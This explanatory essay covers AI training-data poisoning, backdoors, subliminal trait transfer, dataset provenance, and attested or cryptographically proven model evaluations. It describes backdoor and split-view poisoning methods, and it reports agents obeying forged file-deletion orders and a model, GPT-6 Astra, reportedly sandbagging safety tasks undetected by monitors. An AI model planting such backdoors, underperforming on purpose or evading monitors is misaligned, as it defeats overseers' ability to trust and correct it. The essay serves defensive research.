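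Souly and colleagues taught models to produce gibberish because they could measure it straight after pretraining, but this behavior is narrow and not very useful to an attacker. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors survived in three models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters that were pretrained on poisoned web text and then trained on clean data to work as command-line agents. But in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences switched off a backdoor from an earlier round of fine-tuning. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one easy backdoor, measured before the stage of training most likely to remove it.

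### What a filter has to find

If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest of these models was trained on about 260 million documents, of which roughly one in a million were poisoned. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of clean documents would flag about 2.6 million of them. A developer can discard 1% of its web data with little loss, although the same error rate would be unacceptable in a company's email filter.

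The problem is the poisoned documents a filter misses, although it doesn't have to catch them all. Since 100 documents were too few to poison the model, a filter that caught 60% of the 250 would probably have been good enough. But web pages are easy to write, so the attacker can plant more. To let through no more than 100, the filter would have to catch 96% of 2,500 documents, or 99.6% of 25,000.

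The filter also works only if the poisoned data has some recognisable feature. Random tokens are easy to spot, but most attackers would want to teach a model something other than gibberish, and could do so with well-written text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 honest ones from a mathematics dataset. Several anomaly detectors each flagged the oddest 2% of the examples. Most versions of the detectors caught none of the poisoned examples, and the best one missed more than half. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary questions and answers on the subject.

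### A love of owls, passed on in numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger case, in which even a careful reader would find nothing wrong with the data. They called it subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the set-up and repeat part of it:

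1. The researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers.
3. A filter throws out every answer that contains anything except properly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student names owls much more often than a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with other animals and with a general tendency to misbehave. The effect disappeared when the student came from a different base model than the teacher, as when a Qwen model trained on numbers from an OpenAI model.

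A toy model shows why a shared base would matter. Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0. Its answer to a number sequence is 2*a* + *b*, and its fondness for owls is *a*. Raising *a* to 1 produces a teacher that answers 2. The student starts from the same two zeros and learns to answer 2. Training changes each number in proportion to its effect on the answer, so *a* rises twice as fast as *b*, and the student reaches the right answer at *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.4. Its fondness for owls has therefore risen to 0.8, even though its training data contained only numbers.

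Suppose the answer of a student from another family is also 2*a* + *b*, but its fondness for owls is *a* − 2*b*. The same training brings *a* to 0.8 and *b* to 0.4, so its fondness for owls is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.

For a model with many parameters, let δ be the small change that made the teacher, and let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each parameter on the answers. If the student starts where the teacher did and training reduces the squared error, its first small step is proportional to JᵀJδ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

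δ · (JᵀJδ) = |Jδ|²,

which is never negative. To this approximation, the student can't move away from the teacher, whatever the questions are about. A student with a different starting point has a different J, and the guarantee is gone.

### How far the effect reaches

van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B and found it stronger for politicians than for animals. After training on numbers from a teacher that admired Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the control. A simple classifier that tried to tell the teacher's numbers from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. But the effect was weaker in Google's Gemma, and Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral, showed almost none.

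Subliminal learning can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the original weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it mostly disappeared when the student model's standing instructions differed between training and testing. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, however, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced the effect while training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

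Tang and colleagues also found that a shared base isn't strictly necessary for a student model to pick up its teacher's preference for an animal. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference for the chosen animal than every control, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and were pretrained on their data in a different order, 19% did, and the median gain was 0.8 points. The largest gain under these conditions was 61 points, although the strongest results between different models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability.

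Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Owls* that a teacher model's number sequences can pass on more than simple, harmless tastes such as a liking for owls. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. A student trained only on that teacher's numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In these experiments, the teacher and student started from the same base model, and the students showed the behaviour less often than their teachers.

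Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) come closer to a practical attack in *Phantom Transfer*. They used short answers to everyday questions instead of numbers, and the hidden attitude, such as admiration for the United Kingdom, passed between models from different companies. An AI judge given exact details of how the attack worked and which attitude to look for flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples. The attack still worked after another model reworded every answer.

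Detectors do better when they examine the trained model instead of single training examples. When Draganov and colleagues asked models direct questions after training, a judge flagged every poisoned model, but also 30% of clean ones. The questions worked much less well when the attitude appeared only with a trigger. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) takes up the related task of describing what a whole dataset would teach a model.

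### Who wrote the examples

A record of which model wrote the training data helps a developer even when nobody can see the trait in the data or recognise a poisoned example. The developer can avoid training a model on the output of related models, where the effect is strongest. If a model later turns out to have a backdoor, the developer can also find everything that model wrote and retrain without that text.

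A provenance record has to include the model's instructions and any fine-tuning, as well as its name. In the owl experiment, the teacher and the harmless control were the same model, and only the teacher's standing instructions mentioned owls. A signed statement that this model wrote the numbers would therefore be true of both datasets. The company that ran the model also has to report its instructions and fine-tuning honestly.

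Avoiding relatives wouldn't have stopped Draganov and colleagues' attack either. But that attack depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, so 2,000 in a dataset of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in 10,000. An attacker would have to supply a large part of the dataset, and a developer who knows the suppliers can limit how much comes from any one of them. A fixed limit per supplier is less effective against Souly and colleagues' backdoor, since 250 documents fit under almost any limit. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with audits of the dataset and the trained model.

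An attacker can manipulate a model just by choosing which training examples to keep, and a record of each example's source can miss this. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the attack using only examples selected from an ordinary dataset of human preferences. Models trained on the chosen subset took on a persona, or replied in a language that appeared nowhere in it, and the same subset worked on models with different designs. Each example in such a subset could carry a valid mark from an honest source, so provenance records also have to show who selected the examples and from what dataset.

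### When the trainer is the attacker

So far we have assumed that the developer is honest and the data is suspect. A company that pays someone else to train its model has to consider that the data may be sound and the developer dishonest. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. They prove two main results about what a dishonest firm can hide.

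The first method works on any such model and uses a digital signature. A toy version can use the earlier RSA scheme, where the private key is 7 and the public key is the pair (3, 33). An applicant wants to borrow $20,000, and the other details on the form hash to 4. The firm signs 4 with its private key, gets 16, and tells the applicant to ask for $20,016. Inside the model, a hidden routine cubes the last two digits of the amount, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. This matches the hash, so the model approves the loan. A real signature is much longer, so the firm would have to spread it over the least important digits of many entries.

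However often the bank tests the model, it has practically no chance of finding an application on which this model and an honest one disagree, as long as it can't forge signatures. Seeing some of the doctored applications wouldn't let it make a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to make the backdoor survive further training by the bank. The proof assumes that the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, so someone who could inspect the model's workings might find the routine.

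The second result removes that escape for two simpler types of model, in which the firm draws part of the network at random and trains the rest. The firm runs the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even given the full model, the training data and the random numbers, no efficient test can detect the backdoor. For one type of model, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are too hard to solve. For the other, it assumes the same about finding a faint pattern in random data. The proof doesn't extend to the networks behind today's language models, but it shows that no general method can find every backdoor by inspection unless one of those assumptions is false.

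Provenance for the data is useless against this attack, since every item may be honest and carry a valid signature.

Outsiders who can only contribute data are in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who teach a model a secret rule for recognising triggers, purely through the labels on poisoned examples. If 1,000 examples are enough to teach the model the rule, a defender with 1,000 labelled examples could run the same training procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the model can't learn it either, so there is no backdoor. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was easy to learn, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When it was as hard as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

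However, the defender needs correctly labelled examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and the attacker has no reason to provide any. According to Kaneko's result, cryptography doesn't hide an outsider's backdoor, but the backdoor may still be hard to find because there are so many inputs to search.

### One page and its hash

The simplest form of provenance against outsiders is a hash. Some large datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pages or pictures separately, perhaps years after someone compiled the list. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed how to exploit this delay with a "split-view attack", in which the attacker buys an expired domain and puts new material at the listed addresses. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), about $60 would have bought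 control of 0.01%, or about 40,000, of the images in LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million captioned images.

Suppose the list includes a small bookkeeping firm's page that advises readers to keep invoices for six years. The compiler stores a hash of the page next to its address. Two years later, a developer downloads the page, hashes it and compares the new hash with the stored one.

| What the developer finds at the address | Do the hashes match? | What happens |
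|---|---|---|
| The page as the compiler saw it | Yes | The honest page goes in |
| A poisoned page from the domain's new owner | No | The developer rejects the poison |
| The honest page, with a spelling mistake corrected | No | The developer loses an honest page |
| A page that was already hostile when the compiler listed it | Yes | The poison goes in |

A hash check works very well against a new owner who swaps a page's content, however cleverly the replacement is written, because it tests only whether the page has changed. For the same reason, it also rejects a page whose only change is a corrected spelling. Many legitimate pages change between listing and download, if only because they display the date or an advertisement, so the check discards more of a list as the list ages. Whoever compiles the list can avoid this by distributing copies of the pages instead of their addresses, where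 size and copyright allow.

The last row is the serious case. If the bookkeeping firm was a front from the start, or the attacker bought the domain before the dataset's compiler visited it, the data was already poisoned when it was hashed, so it passes the check. Carlini and colleagues' second attack, frontrunning, works this way. Some datasets use snapshots of Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. An attacker who knows roughly when the next snapshot is due can make a hostile edit just before it. Volunteers may undo the edit within minutes, but the snapshot still contains it, and so does the version that a hash would verify. Including only edits that have survived for a few days would help more here than any cryptographic check.

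An attacker also doesn't need to own a website or edit an encyclopedia. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) notes that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in a modern training set, and instead studies text that outsiders can place on other people's sites. If the bookkeeping firm allows comments, a stranger's comment is part of the page. If the firm signed the page, its signature would cover the comment too, just as a mail server's signature covers whatever strangers have sent.

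### Signing datasets and models

The publisher of a dataset hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. As with a message, the signature is needed because someone who can replace the dataset may be able to replace the hashes too. The developer verifies the signature, then hashes each file and compares the results with the manifest. If someone has altered, added or removed a file, the check fails. This would catch a middleman who reduced an honest publisher's dataset to a harmful subset, but not a publisher who did so before signing.

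The same procedure works for a finished model, which is also a set of files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025, and the chipmaker NVIDIA began signing the models in its own catalogue that year. A company that downloads a signed model can check that the files haven't changed since the publisher signed them. But the bank's loan model would also pass this check, because the dishonest firm would sign it.

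A mark that links a model to the data and procedure that produced it would help the bank most. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) found that developers could in theory make checkable statements about their training data, but typically made general claims that nobody could verify.

### Proving what a model was trained on

A link between a model and its training data is harder to make than a signature, because it has to cover months of computation. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as any procedure that lets a trainer convince a verifier that certain data produced a certain model.

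A trainer can build such a proof by keeping a transcript of training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes how the trainer saves copies of the model at intervals, and records the data used between them and the state of the training program. The verifier picks an interval, loads the saved copy from its start, repeats the training on the declared data, and rejects the proof if the result differs too much from the next saved copy.

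Repeating every interval would cost as much as the original training, so the verifier will want to repeat only a few. Suppose there are 1,000 intervals, the trainer used undeclared data in 10 of them, and any repeat of those 10 would expose it. If the verifier repeats 20 at random, the chance of picking at least one of the 10 is about 18%. For a 95% chance it has to repeat about 260, or a quarter of the whole training. Random checks are good at exposing a trainer who cheated throughout. They are much worse at finding one who needed only 250 documents. (A small amount of undeclared data might also change the result by less than the verifier's tolerance, which can't be zero, because the same training rarely gives exactly the same numbers on different machines.)

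One of the two tools that Choi and colleagues add relies on a model briefly fitting data it has just trained on better than expected. If a trainer claims to have used a document in a certain interval, the verifier can look for that temporary improvement in the next saved copy of the model. This exposes a trainer who declares respectable data and then doesn't use it. It doesn't directly reveal an undeclared document, because the verifier needs the document to test for it.

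With the other tool, the trainer commits in advance to the seed, the number from which the program generates all its random choices. This is directly relevant to Goldwasser and colleagues' second attack, which tampers with randomness. They suggest going further by having the verifier supply the random numbers or help generate them, so that a dishonest trainer can't choose a convenient set.

In their experiments, Choi and colleagues caught a wide variety of cheating, including every attack then known on earlier proofs of this type. But a verifier needs the saved copies and the data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* expects commercial developers to hesitate for that reason. Hardware that signs a record of the computation might let developers reveal less. Even a perfect proof shows only that the trainer used the declared data, so it would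 not reveal that the bookkeeping page was already poisoned when the compiler listed it.

### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

Discarding every document whose source can't be verified would lose a great deal of honest text. A developer could instead train on everything and label each document with its source, in the hope that the model will give more weight to the reliable ones. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn to do this without anyone building it in.

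Researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages. In the first, the model saw statements about who each alias was, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about the aliases. Every statement began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the answers (if xyz was Cleopatra, the answers described a queen), and statements with the second never did. In the second stage, the model saw only statements about new aliases, with the same two tags but no questions to show which statements were right.

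Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when the statement had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it grew when the researchers asked only for the name behind an alias. The tags were random strings, so the model must have learned in the first stage which one to rely on. The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters.

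Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar effect in 2024. Putting a fixed string in front of useful documents made a model better at answering questions about their contents. Both results concern whether a model absorbs facts, so they don't show that a tag would stop a backdoor or a subliminal trait, which don't work by persuading the model that a statement is true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also used only artificial data, and say that the work still needs to be repeated with the kind of text that real models train on.

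An attacker can forge these tags as easily as typed labels in a prompt, so a developer would have to strip them from incoming text and add them only after checking a signature. A trusted source that turns bad would also do more damage than before. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time in the first stage, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a statement fitted the answers, so it tended to accept the reliable source's statements even when they were wrong.

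One result is also discouraging for anyone who hopes to train a model to distrust unfamiliar sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave some statements a third tag, which the model had never seen. When they asked for the names behind the aliases, the model did better on these statements than on those from the source it had learned to treat as reliable, and they could not explain why.

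## What does an attested evaluation result prove?

A company that can't find out what went into a model can still ask how the model behaves. Suppose the accountant's firm is choosing a supplier for its mail agent, and one supplier reports that its model resisted 98% of 500 prompt injections. The firm can't repeat the test, because the supplier keeps the model's weights (the numbers set by training) to itself and the test's owner keeps the attacks secret. The figure could mislead the firm in at least six ways:

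- The supplier measured 91% and wrote 98%.
- It tested its best model and sells the firm a cheaper one.
- It left out the hard attacks or changed the scoring.
- It ran the test 27 times and published the best result.
- The model had already met the attacks in training.
- The model performed below its ability. This matters most in tests for dangerous skills, where a low score is the reassuring one.

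### A computer inside a computer

An attestation is a signed statement about which program ran on which inputs. The signature usually comes from hardware, in a trusted execution environment (TEE) or enclave. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an enclave as "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". The processor isolates the enclave and encrypts its memory, so the machine's owner can switch the enclave off but can't read or change what happens inside. The chip also signs hashes of whatever it has loaded, using a private key that no software can extract.

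Schnabl and colleagues designed an evaluation for parties who don't trust one another. The developer won't hand over the weights, the auditor won't show the developer the questions, and outsiders trust neither.

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. The machine starts an enclave from a published program, and the chip hashes the program as it loads. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys, and the chip signs the public one together with the hashes.
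3. The developer and the auditor check that signature and compare the hashes with those of the published program. If they match, the developer encrypts the model so that only this enclave can read it, and the auditor does the same with the test.
4. The enclave decrypts and hashes the model, the test code and the questions. It then runs the test in a sandbox, so that hostile code in the model or the test can't interfere with the hashes.
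5. The test code reduces the answers to a single score. The chip signs the score together with the hashes, and the enclave publishes the record in a public log.
6. An outsider rebuilds the published program from its source code, compares its hash with the one in the record, and verifies the signature with the chip vendor's public key.

For the accountant's supplier, the record might look like this (with made-up hashes):

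```
enclave program   4e1f...
model             91c7...
test code         0b3a...
test questions    d25e...
result            490 of 500 attacks resisted
signature         verifies with the chip vendor's public key
```

If the real result was 455 and the supplier changes it to 490, the signature no longer verifies. If the supplier swaps the hard attacks for easy ones, the fourth hash changes. The firm will notice the swap only if the auditor has published the correct hash, since the firm can't tell from "d25e" alone which attacks were used.

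The model's hash raises a similar problem. It identifies the model that took the test but doesn't show that the same model will read the firm's mail, so the supplier could prove a true score for a model that the firm never uses. To prevent this, Schnabl and colleagues have the supplier run the model it sells in an enclave too. This enclave checks the model's hash against the log before it answers, and the chip signs each reply along with the prompt, the model's hash and the score.

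### A prototype and its price

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves and tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), XSum (news articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (real users' messages, some of which try to provoke toxic replies). The enclave had no graphics processor (GPU) and little memory, so they quantized the model, storing each weight at lower precision (4 bits). For comparison, they ran the quantized model on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

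| | Enclave | Same cores, no enclave | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

At these prices the enclave cost nearly 50 times as much as the GPU. (Schnabl and colleagues say 21.7 times in their introduction, but by their own prices that is the ratio for the ordinary processor without an enclave.) The shielding slowed the model by only about 10%. Most of the extra cost came from running without a GPU, and some from renting a larger machine.

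Newer GPUs, however, support enclaves. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues measured the slowdown for a similar Llama model on an NVIDIA H100. The enclave reduced throughput by about 3% with 64 requests at a time, which is closer to how an evaluation would run, and by 15% with one request at a time. So for a model that fits on one such GPU, the slowdown is no longer much of an objection.

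An attested score applies to the exact copy of the model that was tested. The signed MMLU score of 51.4% belongs to the 4-bit copy, while the 16-bit model would score closer to 59%. Schnabl and colleagues' design lets an enclave do the quantizing and sign a statement that the copy came from the original, but the two scores would still differ. Signing a score also doesn't reduce its sampling error. With 500 questions, chance alone can move a score of 51.4% by about 4.4 points in either direction.

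### Proofs that need no trusted chip

Anyone who relies on an enclave has to trust the chip's vendor and hope nobody has broken the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by using cryptography to convince someone that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it.

Many such proofs turn the whole calculation into polynomials and test them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 or less can agree at no more than 1,000 points. If the verifier picks one of two billion points at random, a prover who has changed even one step of the calculation has at most a one in two million chance of passing. Real systems choose from far more points, and they add random masks to hide the secret numbers.

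In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied zero-knowledge proofs to evaluations. The developer publishes a hash of the weights and a proof for each test answer. Anyone can check that all the answers came from weights with that hash, and then calculate the score from them.

The proofs keep the weights secret but reveal the general type of model, and a simple bundle of proofs also reveals every answer. A competitor could use those answers to train a copy. The developer can hide the answers by adding another proof that reveals only the final score, but this takes more computation and prevents outsiders from looking for problems that the developer didn't test for. In South and colleagues' example, a face recognition system has good overall accuracy, and only the individual results show that it does much better on white and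 male faces. An enclave can hide both the answers and the test questions, though its secrecy again depends on the hardware.

South and colleagues' proofs were very slow. As late as November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) called zero-knowledge proofs impractical for language models, citing a system that took 2,646 seconds per token. Proving has since become much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives figures for a new system and for FlashProve, a rival from Anthropic.

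| Model | Parameters | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT (2024) | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds for one token | Yes |
| LLaMA-2-7B (2025) | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds for one token | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick, with FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion | about 111 tokens a second | Yes |

The hardware differs from row to row, but not nearly enough to explain the change. At FlashProve's speed, a test of 500 questions with 1,024 tokens each would take about 77 minutes on one H100. By default, FlashProve checks only the token that follows each stretch of text, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. Sable checks a whole reply, including where it stops, but it isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights, so Sable is meant for models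 whose weights are already public.

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 71 to 93 times the time a normal server needs to read the same text. A developer can wait that long for one evaluation, but hardly for every reply to a customer.

Both systems prove results for a copy of the model that calculates in whole numbers, because ordinary GPU arithmetic gives slightly different results depending on how the server batches its work. Sable's copy chooses the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Sable's copies of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU. A supplier who proves a score with the copy and then serves the original has therefore proved the score only for a similar model.

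Song proposes to check random samples of the ordinary computation instead, with an allowance for rounding. But at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and always pass. Lowering that limit to 10% means the proof takes about 6.6 times as much compute.

### Guessing the model from its answers

If a supplier offers neither enclaves nor proofs, the firm can still send prompts and judge from the replies whether it is getting the model it paid for. Cai and colleagues tested several versions of this kind of substitution detector in 2025.

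Earlier researchers had trained classifiers that recognised different models by their style about 98% of the time. Cai and colleagues trained four such classifiers to tell models from their own quantized copies, which are cheaper to run. Their accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

They also tried a statistical test that compares a sample of the supplier's replies with a sample from the real model. They set it to raise a false alarm for 5% of honest suppliers. With large models, the test had some success when every reply came from the quantized copy. When only 20% did, it flagged the supplier about 5% of the time, no more often than an honest one. With smaller models, it usually did no better than that even when every reply came from the copy.

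The arithmetic explains why mixing works so well for a dishonest supplier. The test measures a squared distance between the two sets of replies. If P is the real model, Q the substitute and s the share of replies that come from the substitute, then

distance²(P, mixture) = s² × distance²(P, Q).

With s at 0.2, only 4% of the signal remains, and the tester needs roughly 25 times as many replies to detect it. Proofs don't have this problem. In South and colleagues' design, a customer can pick any past reply and challenge the supplier to prove that it came from the model with the published hash. If 20% of replies came from a substitute, 20 random challenges would catch at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%.

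A supplier can also recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the real model. Comparing the model's token probabilities gives a much stronger signal than comparing text, but the supplier can stop returning them. Honest suppliers can also appear to be substituting a different model. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to various commercial services with random sampling turned off, and no reply exactly matched that of their own copy of the model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) shows that companies hosting the same nominal model differ enough for a tester to identify which one is answering.

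Detectors do better when the substitute is an entirely different model. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared answers to safety questions and clearly separated 13 of 14 model identities. It first measured how often each service's results differed between repeated runs, because that sets the false alarm rate. The median was 2.8% of questions with one scoring method and 25% with another, so a threshold that suits one method would be useless with the other. The paper also found a service whose answers had changed on 33.6% of questions in two months under the same model name, when variation between repeated runs would explain only 2.0%.

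Leong found something similar in trials where agents received forged orders to delete files. Some services return a "fingerprint" with each reply that identifies the server configuration that produced it. With the same type of system prompt and attack, GPT-4.1 attempted the deletion in 1 of 126 trials under one fingerprint and in 16 of 74 under another. A safety score for "GPT-4.1" would have depended on which server configuration produced the replies.

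Leong's comparisons over time look even more dramatic but are weaker evidence. GPT-5.4 attempted the deletion in every trial in July 2026 and in none on 19 August. GPT-5.2 attempted it in no trials in July, in 24.2% on 14 August and in 9.3% two days later. The scripts, the wording or the whole experiment differed between these periods, so Leong can't say how much of the change came from the models. When Leong repeated the same test of GPT-4.1-mini within a day, the results hardly changed.

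An enclave that signed every reply would have shown whether the model's hash had changed between July and August. But the hash would also change after an update that didn't affect safety, so only another test would show whether the update had affected it.

### What the signature leaves open

Attestation deals with some of the six problems much better than others.

| How the score could mislead | What an attestation adds |
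|---|---|
| The supplier altered the number | The signature fails |
| It sells another model | The hashes differ, provided that the model on sale also runs in an enclave |
| It used another test | The hashes differ, provided that the auditor has published the right ones |
| It published only its best run | Nothing by itself |
| The questions had leaked | The enclave can keep secret questions secret, but can't undo an earlier leak |
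| The model didn't try | Nothing |

The best evidence on selected runs comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.)

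To see how much luck alone was worth, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other companies' models could have fitted in the gap, since four models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 21 points either way, which corresponds to a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 identical copies would on average score two standard errors too high, or roughly 20 points. Real versions differ in quality as well, so choosing among them gains more. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. (Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but give it as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.)

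The accountant's supplier could do the same with attested results. Suppose its model truly resists 98% of attacks, and each run uses 500 new ones. An average run has 10 failures, but the best of 27 runs will typically have about 4, so the supplier can publish that run's score of 99.2%. All 27 attestations are genuine. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave publishes its own result, but they assume that nobody blocks its communications. A supplier who controls the network could cut the connection before a bad score is published. If the test is public, the supplier can also test every version on its own machines, without an enclave, and have only the best one attested.

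An attested MMLU score also can't show that the model was seeing the questions for the first time, because they have been public since 2020. Encryption helps keep a new test secret, but a developer can still raise a model's score a lot by training it on similar questions. Singh and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of Chatbot Arena data and tested them on a separate benchmark of the same style. The models won 23.5% of comparisons with no Arena data and 49.9% when it made up 70% of the training mixture, but the Arena data helped little on other tasks.

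An enclave can't measure how hard a model tried, because the answers really are the model's whether or not it could have given better ones. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, November 2026) reported OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra had underperformed on some safety research tasks and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it.

### Announcing the test in advance

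Reporting only selected runs is easier to prevent. The developer and the auditor can publish a dated, signed plan before testing begins that gives the hashes of the model and the test, the number of runs and the scoring rule. Each attestation includes the plan's hash. If the plan specifies three runs and the log contains two, anyone can see that one is missing and ask why. Medical researchers register their trials for much the same reason.

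The scoring rule can greatly change the result. In one of Leong's experiments, 29 services received 50 differently worded forged orders. Leong had decided beforehand to count a deletion only if the protected folder's full path appeared in the agent's request, which covered requests naming that folder or one inside it. By that rule, the average rate was 1.21%. Many agents had asked to delete the larger folder that contained the protected one, which on a real computer would normally destroy both. Counting those requests gives 12.9%, and counting every request to delete anything gives 20.2%. A developer free to choose the rule after the test could report whichever figure it preferred. Leong's rule, though fixed in advance, was arguably the worst of the three, so a plan should also let outsiders object to the scoring before the test starts.

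The date has to come from an independent party. In another experiment, Leong hashed the test prompts but didn't deposit the hash with such a party before collecting data, so Leong describes the hashing as protection against picking convenient prompts, not as formal preregistration. A public log with its own timestamps would supply the missing date.

Whoever controls the test can also enforce publication. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including those for private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once. When the test is secret, Schnabl and colleagues' design gives the auditor a simple way to enforce such rules. Every new enclave has new keys, so the auditor has to encrypt the questions again for each run. The auditor can therefore count the runs, even if the supplier cuts the connection before the score appears.

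## What should be done with honest material that nobody has signed?

A missing entry in an auditor's log is suspicious because the supplier announced three runs and every run should have left a record. Most honest material arrives without anyone having promised a record or signature. After a flood, a newspaper's picture editor might receive 1,000 photographs from the public, most of them unsigned because the senders' phones don't sign pictures. A rule that admits only signed photographs would throw out nearly all the honest ones, and a similar rule for text would throw out most of the web text that developers train models on. Before adopting such a rule, the editor needs to know how much more likely an unsigned photograph is to be fake than a signed one.

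### What a missing signature is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the 1,000 photographs are fakes and that no fake has a valid signature. The answer then depends on coverage, meaning how many of the 900 honest photographs are signed.

| | 5% coverage | 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Honest photographs with a signature | 45 | 855 |
| Honest photographs without one | 855 | 45 |
| Fakes, all without one | 100 | 100 |
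| Share of unsigned photographs that are fake | 10.5% | 69% |

Before looking for a signature, the editor would put the chance of a fake at 10%. If 5% of honest material is signed, finding no signature raises that chance to 10.5%, a change too small to be much use. If 95% is signed, finding no signature raises it to 69%.

Bayes' rule gives the general result. If c is the coverage and m is the share of fakes that have a valid signature, then

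odds of a fake, given no signature = odds of a fake beforehand × (1 − m) / (1 − c).

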